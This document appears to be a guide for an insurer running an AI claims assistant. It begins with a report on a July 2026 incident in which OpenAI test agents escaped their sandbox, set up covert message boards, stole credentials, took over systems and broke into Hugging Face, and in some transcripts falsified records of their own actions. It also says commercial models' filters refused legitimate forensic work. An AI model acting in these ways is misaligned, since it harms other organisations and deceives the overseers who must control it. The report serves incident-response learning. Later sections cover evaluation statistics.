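In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but judging by the changes it announced afterwards, the plan wasn't clear enough about when staff should escalate strange behaviour or who could stop a test. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines within days, but the first commercial AI models it tried to use in its investigation refused to help.

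The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both companies concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

### OpenAI's response

The first warnings came weeks before the intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, a team at the company noticed in late May that an agent was using an internal software service as a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

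Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running less than six hours after opening the incident, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

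OpenAI didn't know this yet. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Another alert followed on 19 July. While investigating it, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because of the intrusion, which made OpenAI realise that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

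The table gives the main delays, with times in UTC, and the part of a plan that might have shortened each one.

| From | To | Delay | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team notices the message board in late May | OpenAI opens a security incident on 5 July | About 40 days | A shared picture across teams |
| Alert on 27 June | Break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July | 14 days | A severity trigger |
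| Tests resume on 7 July | Agents reach the internet at 00:06 on 8 July | About a day at most | Complete eradication |
| Agents take the first secrets from Hugging Face on 11 July | OpenAI finds the connection on 20 July | 9 days | A way to compare evidence with other companies |
| Alert at 12:03 on 19 July | Staff begin to stop the tests at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Decision rights and a time limit |
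| OpenAI finds the connection on 20 July | Weights locked by 23 July, training stopped on 25 July, one more checkpoint shut down on 29 July | 3, 5 and 9 days | A complete inventory of models |

All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a weekend. The last came at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is headquartered. The timing may be a coincidence, but it supports the earlier advice to run some tests at night or on a weekend.

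### Why nobody stopped the tests sooner

The staff on duty on 27 June may have thought the activity was normal, since the agents were supposed to be hacking. A severity trigger in the plan can remove the need for that judgement, for example by requiring a pause whenever an agent is active outside its own test machine, whatever the explanation. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 and a break-in at another company costs $5 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if there is more than a 0.4% chance that the problem is real, by the same calculation as for automatic switches to a fallback.

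A pause in June might not have prevented the intrusion, because the same models could have behaved the same way in a later test. The delay on 19 July more clearly caused harm. After the alert but before anyone began to stop the tests, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They had full control of a machine underneath the test environment by 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48.

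If staff had taken 30 minutes to hear about the alert and another 30 to decide, the tests would have stopped at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI's report doesn't show how much of the five and a half hours went on diagnosis and how much on getting a decision. The remedy depends on that split, because better logs speed up diagnosis, while a decision is faster when the person on duty already has the authority to make it.

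### What each team knew

By 5 July, two groups had seen the message board, one team in May and the on-call responders in June. But the leaders of the July response didn't know it existed or understand why it mattered. They treated the outage as a flaw in one piece of software, fixed the flaw, reported it to the software's maker and let the tests resume two days later.

A simple remedy is to keep one list of past alerts and odd observations for each system and require responders to read it before they approve a restart. The list should be open to researchers as well as security staff, since researchers are often the first to see a model do something strange.

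Each company also had part of the evidence. Hugging Face found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers during its investigation, though it is unclear when. If it found the name before 17 July, and the companies had compared technical details when OpenAI first got in touch, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before agents took over part of its own network. A contingency plan should therefore list contacts for security teams at important suppliers and customers, and include an agreed way to exchange evidence with them.

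### What the clean-up left behind

The July rebuild removed the message board, the shared credentials and the known flaw, but it did not change the models. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board was in use, and agents set up a new message board less than three days after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, so keeping the same models left one cause of the incident in place.

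On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found secret key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. They used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI hadn't yet discovered that the key had been stolen, so nobody knew to replace it. Deleting the intruders' accounts would not have helped, because anyone with the key could make new ones.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and began a full rebuild of the affected computers and databases. This clean-up was much more thorough than the first. But on 29 July, six days after locking the weights, OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint from the same model family. An up-to-date inventory of every copy would have included this checkpoint.

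### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, and nobody raised the priority of the alerts as they should have, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later report. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that the AI tools connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team.

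The agents' last recorded action, on Monday 13 July, came almost 58 hours after they took the first secrets, and most of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends planting fake credentials as well. Legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so any use is a strong warning, whereas the agents' early probes were individually too weak to trigger an escalation.

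After finding the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution. This was wise because the agents had disguised much of what they took, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that it says would usually take days. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), many of the records came from an outside computer that OpenAI's agents had used as a base, and Hugging Face copied them while stopping the attack. This was lucky, because most victims can't expect to obtain an intruder's own logs.

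The agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models. OpenAI reports that its agents also ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### AI models that refused to help

Hugging Face first sent the attack logs over the internet to commercial AI models, which Fortune reported were Anthropic's. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

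Hugging Face advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident, and SANS argues that only a tested model counts as a fallback. A provider may offer to lift its filters for trusted investigators, but responders may not have time to get an exception.

The insurer should test its chosen model on realistic material, such as the logs from a past exercise, including the doctored invoices. It should check whether the model accepts the logs, whether it finds the known attack steps, and whether it invents any others. The model should have no tools or network access, since an attacker's logs may contain instructions meant for whoever analyses them. A small company without suitable computers could arrange the test through an outside forensic firm, and should ask which model the firm would use.

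### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August together with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By then some of the changes were in place, but others had only been promised.

| Change | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning in training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
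| Round-the-clock alerts to security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes | In use |
| A pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | In use |
| Severity triggers for misbehaving models | In development |
| Named decision rights for pausing tests, isolating systems, notifying others and approving a restart | Planned |
| A tool to stop tests across the whole company | In development |
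| Automatic shutdown if nobody responds to an alert | In development |

The 30-minute rule is the most useful of these for other organisations to copy. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the test unless someone shows that the alert is false. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and the June alert might not have qualified. The framework for deciding which alerts qualify was still unfinished in August.

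OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI used what it learned from the same incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the result is weaker evidence that it would catch a new incident. A fairer test would use an incident that played no part in the system's design.

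The company paused some training while it strengthened its security. At the end of August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

Most information about the response comes from the two companies. Their accounts agree on the dates of the intrusion and the stolen credentials, so those facts are fairly reliable. OpenAI's admission that it missed warnings is also credible, because the company had little to gain from making it up. However, the wording differs between the technical report, where early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and the summary published the same day, where they "should have".

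The best-known outside review did not examine OpenAI's response. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the July takeover of its network as outside the review's scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check key findings, but as an expert assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

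METR's review raises a question about how reliable the agents' transcripts are as evidence. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. In around 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, investigators should compare an agent's transcript with network and server logs that the agent can't edit, as Hugging Face did with its own platform logs.

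Both companies have revised their public accounts since July. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends these revisions and argues that changing a claim silently would be the real failure. The message templates in a contingency plan should therefore leave room for dated corrections.

Critics have focused on accountability. Schneier asks why US prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

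Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they probably were. The published accounts don't include how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff correctly dismissed that summer, so outsiders can't calculate how often a stricter rule would have stopped harmless tests. The case is good evidence that these gaps can lead to serious damage, but it doesn't establish how common they are or whether the new rules will work.

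### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission can demand documents that outside reviewers may never see. In October 2026, its AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

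As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings in December or January. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The Act's exemption for research poses a legal difficulty because both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures. The timing may also complicate matters because the intrusion took place about three weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. However, the rules for general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year.

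## Testing accuracy and reliability

After a breach, the claims assistant's test scores must match its pre-attack scores before it resumes paying claims. The insurer can judge this only if it already has a sound test and knows how much the scores vary by chance. The same steps apply before a first launch.

### State the task and the cost of each error

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI bodies, advises evaluators to write down why they are testing, what exactly they are measuring and what they are leaving out. NIST's *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) offers a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own goals.

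The claims assistant's task might be to pay valid claims of up to €1,000 and pass everything else to a handler. It can err by paying an invalid claim, which costs the insurer €450 on average, or by passing on a valid claim it could have paid, which takes a handler a few minutes and might cost €10.

### Choose the measure

Suppose the insurer tests the assistant on 1,000 past claims of €1,000 or less, of which 100 are invalid.

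| | Valid claims (900) | Invalid claims (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant pays | 840 | 20 |
| Assistant passes to a handler | 60 | 80 |

The assistant is right on 920 claims, so its accuracy is 92%. That sounds good until one notices that a program that paid every claim would score 90%. Three other measures look only at how well the assistant catches invalid claims:

- **Recall** is the share of invalid claims it catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
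- **Precision** is the share of the claims it passes on that really are invalid: 80 of 140, or 57%.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 67% here.

None of these includes the cost of errors. The 20 wrong payments cost €9,000 and the 60 unnecessary checks €600, a total of €9,600. A more cautious setting might catch 95 of the invalid claims but also send 200 valid ones for unnecessary checks. Its accuracy would fall to 79.5%, but its errors would cost only €4,250. An insurer that chose the more accurate setting would pay more than twice as much for errors.

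The result depends on how common invalid claims are. If only 1% were invalid and the error rates stayed the same, the first setting would cost about €1,560 per 1,000 claims and the cautious one about €2,430. The test therefore needs a realistic mix of claims, or the insurer has to adjust the figures to match the real mix.

### Draw the test items

A model's score on a public benchmark can be a poor guide to how well it will do a particular job. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 14 off-the-shelf models on 507 simulated business tasks, including 100 in car insurance. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of the retail tasks but only 8% of the car insurance tasks. On average, the 14 models completed 59% of tasks in retail, the highest of any area, and 33% in car insurance, the lowest.

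NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), also known as AI 800-3, makes a related distinction. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on one fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. The insurer needs generalized accuracy because it wants to know about next month's claims. The simplest way to estimate it is to test the system on a random sample of recent claims. A test made up of claims that staff remember as interesting would be harder than the real work.

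A test item is contaminated if the system has already had access to the answer. In the claims assistant, this can happen in at least three ways. The insurer may have fine-tuned the model on the same claims. The customer's file may contain the handler's decision, which the assistant can look up. Developers may also have repeatedly adjusted the instructions until the assistant got the old test claims right, in which case the score no longer predicts performance on new claims.

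Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found apparent effects of such tuning. They retested published models on AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 questions in each year's test set. LIMR scored 10 points higher than the model it was built from on the 2024 questions, but about a point lower on the 2025 questions. With so few questions, chance may explain part of the difference, but several models showed the same pattern.

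NAAIMES recommends keeping test questions or answers private. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, beginning with models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The insurer can also test on unseen data by using claims that arrived after the model's release and hiding everything in each claim's file that dates from after the decision.

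It can also compare accuracy on old and new items. If the assistant gets 95% of 500 old claims right and 90% of 500 new ones, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The new claims may be harder, though, so a handler should compare the difficulty of the two sets before anyone attributes the gap to contamination.

### Check the answer key and the grader

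Wrong answer keys are common, even in widely used benchmarks. An earlier check found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only the other 26. Accuracy was clearly higher on those 26 tasks than on all 50. The models' confidence also matched their results better, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

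The insurer's answer key consists of past decisions by handlers, who also make mistakes. If the key is wrong on 3% of claims, a perfect assistant would score 97%. Two handlers should decide each test claim independently, without seeing the assistant's answer, and a third should settle disagreements.

Evaluators often use another AI model to grade written answers, such as the assistant's claim summaries. Its errors change the score as follows:

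measured score = a × s + (1 − a) × f

Here a is the true share of good summaries, s is the share of good summaries the grader accepts, and f is the share of bad ones it accepts. Suppose s is 98% and f is 20%. If 92% of the summaries are good, the measured score is 91.8%, which is close to the true share only because the two kinds of grading error nearly cancel out. If a breach then reduces the true share to 80%, the measured score is 82.4%, a drop of about 9 points when the true drop is 12.

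The insurer can correct the score by rearranging the formula to a = (measured score − f) ÷ (s − f), but it needs to know s and f. NAAIMES advises checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. However, 200 random summaries would contain only about 16 bad ones, and if the grader accepted three of those, the true value of f could be anywhere from 7% to 43%. The insurer should therefore add summaries it knows to be bad. Adding more AI graders helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The nine-model panel, for example, was only about as informative as two independent judges.

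A simple program can often do the grading instead. Li and colleagues checked whether the right database records had changed and whether anything else had changed by mistake. Many failed attempts ended normally after valid actions, so a grader that read only the final message could have passed them. For the claims assistant, the payment record is better evidence than the message telling the customer the money is on its way.

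### Run the test

Tests should run the assistant with the same model version, instructions, tools and settings that customers will get. Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy changes the system under test. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly across the questions from one third to 100%. Its average score is 67%. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, and the score rises to 75%.

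A single run on a small test gives little information about a model's accuracy. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, including one with 30 questions and one with 40. Changing only the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices, moved scores by 5 to 15 points. They call this a standard deviation, but random answers to 30 questions can't produce one much above 9 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8.

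They also retested models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning. Of the models built on one small DeepSeek model, only one showed clear gains across the benchmarks. Three of the others, the OpenRS models, showed no significant improvement, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. These are small models from early 2025, so the figures don't describe current systems, but the statistical problem still affects any test with 30 questions.

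Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. This is good advice, but more runs don't reduce the error that comes from having few questions. In an example by Miller, the model's chance of being right varies evenly from zero to one across the questions. By his formula, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) for 30 questions is 9.1 percentage points with one run, 5.8 with ten, and 5.3 with unlimited runs.

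If the insurer can collect only 1,000 answers, it will measure average accuracy better by running 1,000 claims once each than by running 500 claims twice each. It still needs repeated runs to find out how consistent the assistant is.

### Compute the uncertainty

For a share of correct answers p on n independent items, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 92% correct on 1,000 claims, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 1,000), or 0.86 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 90.3% to 93.7%. If the insurer repeated the test many times with new claims, about 95% of the resulting intervals would include the true accuracy.

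The 80% recall is a rough estimate because it comes from only 100 invalid claims. By the same formula, its standard error is 4 points and its confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. An insurer worried about wrong payments should include more invalid claims in its sample and then adjust the results for the actual proportion of invalid claims.

Miller recommends this method, which relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reply that many specialised tests are too small for it. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have included the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The method breaks down at extreme scores. For 19 correct answers out of 20, it gives an interval from 85% to 105%, and for 20 out of 20, an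 interval of zero width, as if the system could never fail.

They recommend two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval, which gives 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and updates that assumption with the results. The Bayesian method also works for measures that are not simple averages. For the F1 score of 67% above, it gives about 59% to 73%.

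Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies in their main simulations from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which somewhat favours that method. When they varied the distribution, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the standard formula. The dispute matters little for large tests. For a score of 920 out of 1,000, the Wilson interval is 90.2% to 93.5%, almost the same as Miller's. The Wilson interval takes no more work, so the insurer may as well use it every time.

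Small-sample methods matter most when a test finds no failures, because the true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The insurer requires 300 runs without a failure for each doctored document, but that result would not rule out a failure rate of about 1%. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the insurer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) includes the same warning for repeated runs of one task.

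In AI 800-3, NIST fits a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the document, describes a trial of the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method often gave narrower intervals than simple averaging. It also separated differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. For example, models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and questions about logical fallacies, but they answered each table question more consistently.

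The method needs more assumptions and someone who can check them. The simple formula is usually enough for a single system and a random sample of claims.

### Allow for items that belong together

All these formulas assume independent items. Suppose the 1,000 items are really five questions about each of 200 documents. An assistant that misreads a document may get all five wrong. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

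design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With five questions per group and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 3, from 0.86 to 1.49 points, and the interval widens to 89.1% to 94.9%. The 1,000 items contain about as much information as 333 independent ones. The effect can be larger in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one, a design effect of about 9.

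*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated a correlation of 0.74 between variants of the same school mathematics problem, but only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same software project. In the mathematics test, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals included the true score only 51% of the time.

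Qiu also tested whether results from earlier evaluations could predict the extra uncertainty. For average scores, intervals corrected this way included the true value 93% to 98% of the time. Using earlier results helps when a test has very few groups, because the usual correction estimates the differences between groups from the test itself. When all 40 programming tasks came from a single project, intervals with the usual correction never contained the true score, while those based on earlier results contained it about 94% of the time. The mathematics results come from one small model, so other systems may have different correlations.

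An insurer's claims also come in groups, for instance by repair shop, customer or hailstorm. A sample of 1,000 claims from 20 repair shops is much weaker evidence than 1,000 claims from 500 shops. The same applies to attacks. If a doctored invoice fails to fool the system in 300 runs, the insurer has learned about that invoice but very little about other doctored invoices.

### Measure success every time

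Two assistants with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how consistently they complete tasks. If an assistant has a 90% chance of completing every task, its chance of completing a given task eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If another assistant always completes half of the tasks and completes the other half 80% of the time, its average is also 90%, but its chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row is 58%.

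The second assistant is easier to manage, because staff can find the unreliable half and send those claims to a handler. To do that, they have to run each task several times and keep the results for each task.

Researchers write the chance of succeeding in all k attempts as pass^k and the chance of succeeding at least once as pass@k. Most business uses call for pass^k, but pass@k matters for security. For example, an attacker who can resubmit a doctored invoice that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

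*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, reports results for eight runs of each task. The last column shows the values the middle column would have if every task were equally hard for the model.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 8 runs | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% | Below 0.1% |
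| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | Below 0.1% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average, but only GLM-5.2 has tasks it completes every time. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times and found similar differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and completed 47.5% of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7% and completed 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% every time. A demonstration that showed the best of several attempts would make Qwen3.8-27B look far more reliable than it is.

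To estimate pass^k, the chance that k runs in a row all succeed, researchers take all possible sets of k runs from the n recorded and calculate what share contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, only one of the 45 possible sets of eight contains only successes, which gives 2.2%. *AgentWorld* (2026) presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten runs are too few to support that claim. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance of eight in a row is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The method gives 2.2% after eight successes, 20% after nine and 100% after ten, so it is accurate only as an average over many tasks.

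The broadest reliability study so far, by Rabanser and colleagues, covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers ran each task five times on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files. They used 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One measure scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36.

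Accuracy rose considerably over the period, while overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which is a concern for anyone automating payments.

The study's sample of 26 customer-service tasks is small, and its overall reliability score depends on how the researchers weighted the parts. They were right to leave safety out of the score, since a good average could hide one disastrous action. The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so newer systems may do better. However, the results from *FinancialAuditBench* suggest that some of them still have a gap between average and repeated success.

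Official guidance has been slower to take this up. NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision and does not cover a system's confidence. The comment comes from the group behind the reliability study and recommends that group's measures, but the objection is sound. NAAIMES leaves tests of agents out of its guide and refers readers to the reliability study.

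### Check whether its confidence means anything

The 2019 expert group's checklist includes a question about what happens when a system returns a low confidence score. Sending such cases to a person is sensible, but it works only if the score is related to the chance of an error.

A system is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To check this, the insurer can sort the test claims by confidence:

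| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 570 (95%) | 3 points |
| 90% | 300 | 270 (90%) | 0 points |
| 70% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims: 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 points. That is fairly good, but if the insurer sent the 100 least certain claims to handlers, the handlers would catch only 20 of the 80 errors.

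The assistant is reasonably calibrated but poor at discrimination, or distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer are picked at random, the correct one has the higher confidence 64% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Good calibration alone doesn't show which claims to check, because an assistant that was right 92% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 92% confidence for every claim.

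The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The assistant scores 0.073, and reporting 92% confidence every time would score 0.074. The assistant's confidence scores are therefore barely more useful than a constant 92%, and the insurer would do better to choose claims for checking by amount or type.

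Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A supplier's claim that its model is "well calibrated" is therefore not enough to justify letting confident answers through unchecked.

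### Compare the restored system with the old one

Suppose the insurer has restored the assistant after a breach and runs it on the same 1,000 claims as before. It now gets 40 claims wrong that it used to get right, and 25 right that it used to get wrong. The change is (25 − 40) ÷ 1,000, or −1.5 points. The standard error depends only on the claims whose result changed:

standard error = √(40 + 25 − (25 − 40)² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.80 points

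The 95% interval for the change runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 points. If the insurer had compared only the two totals, 92% and 90.5%, as if they came from different claims, the interval would have been −4.0 to +1.0. Miller recommends comparing results item by item because this narrows the interval without extra testing.

The interval includes zero, but it also includes a loss of 3 points, so it would be misleading to report only that the restored system shows "no significant difference". The insurer needs to know whether it can rule out an unacceptable decline, and failing to prove a decline doesn't establish that.

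Medical researchers solve the same problem by setting a maximum permitted loss in advance. A new treatment passes only if the whole interval stays within that limit. With a permitted loss of 2 points, the restored assistant has not passed, because its interval extends to −3.1. The test has not shown that the loss is more than 2 points either, so the result is inconclusive. The assistant should not make payments without human approval until the insurer knows more.

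The permitted drop in accuracy should reflect what errors cost. A drop of two percentage points means 20 more errors per 1,000 claims, which would cost €200 if they were all unnecessary checks and €9,000 if they were all wrong payments. A separate, much stricter limit for wrong payments therefore makes sense. The insurer must set both limits before anyone sees the results, or it may end up loosening them until the assistant passes.

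It should also work out the number of claims in advance. If d is the share of items whose result changes and L is the permitted loss, a restored system that is really as good as the old one will pass four times out of five when:

n = 7.85 × d ÷ L²

If 6.5% of results change and the permitted loss is 2 points, the insurer needs about 1,300 claims. Halving the permitted loss would quadruple that number. Miller uses the same kind of calculation to show that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference under typical assumptions.

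If the assistant really has become 1.5 points worse, the insurer would need about 10,000 claims before the interval typically excluded a 2-point loss. It will learn more by reading the 40 claims that the assistant used to get right and now gets wrong than by adding new ones. Perhaps 30 of them involve a genuine repair guideline that disappeared when staff restored an old copy of the document store. After putting the guideline back, staff should also test the assistant on fresh claims, because they have now tuned it to the old ones.

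Nondeterminism, rather than the breach, may also explain some of the 65 changes. If the insurer has results from two runs of the old version, it can count how many claims changed between them. If about 60 did, most of the 65 are probably ordinary variation. A more sensitive comparison uses several runs of each claim before and after. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired data, to compare the number of successes per task. This can detect a general decline from five successes in five runs to four, which a single run would often miss.

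### Report the result

Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems will have to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them. A bare "92% accurate" would be of little use to a deployer. To be able to check the figure, a reader needs:

- the exact version and settings of the whole system, including instructions and tools
- where the items came from, how the evaluators chose them, and how many separate groups they form
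- who made the answer key, and how often the grader disagreed with people
- the score and its interval, with each kind of error shown separately
- the number of runs, and the share of tasks that succeeded every time
- the permitted loss and the date when someone set it
- every change to the test after the first results came in.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend publishing the code, prompts and outputs. But published items from a private test can end up in the next model's training data, and insurance claims contain personal data. The insurer can instead publish the method and the totals, let an auditor see the individual results under a confidentiality agreement, and keep a few hundred unused claims for the next time it has to restore the system.

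## Getting the same output from the same input

Most AI services can return different answers to the same input even with every random element switched off. This may account for some of the 65 changed results in the insurer's comparison of its old and restored assistants. Engineers now understand the main cause and can remove it, though this usually makes the service somewhat slower.

### How a model picks the next token

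A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns these scores into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ ÷ T)

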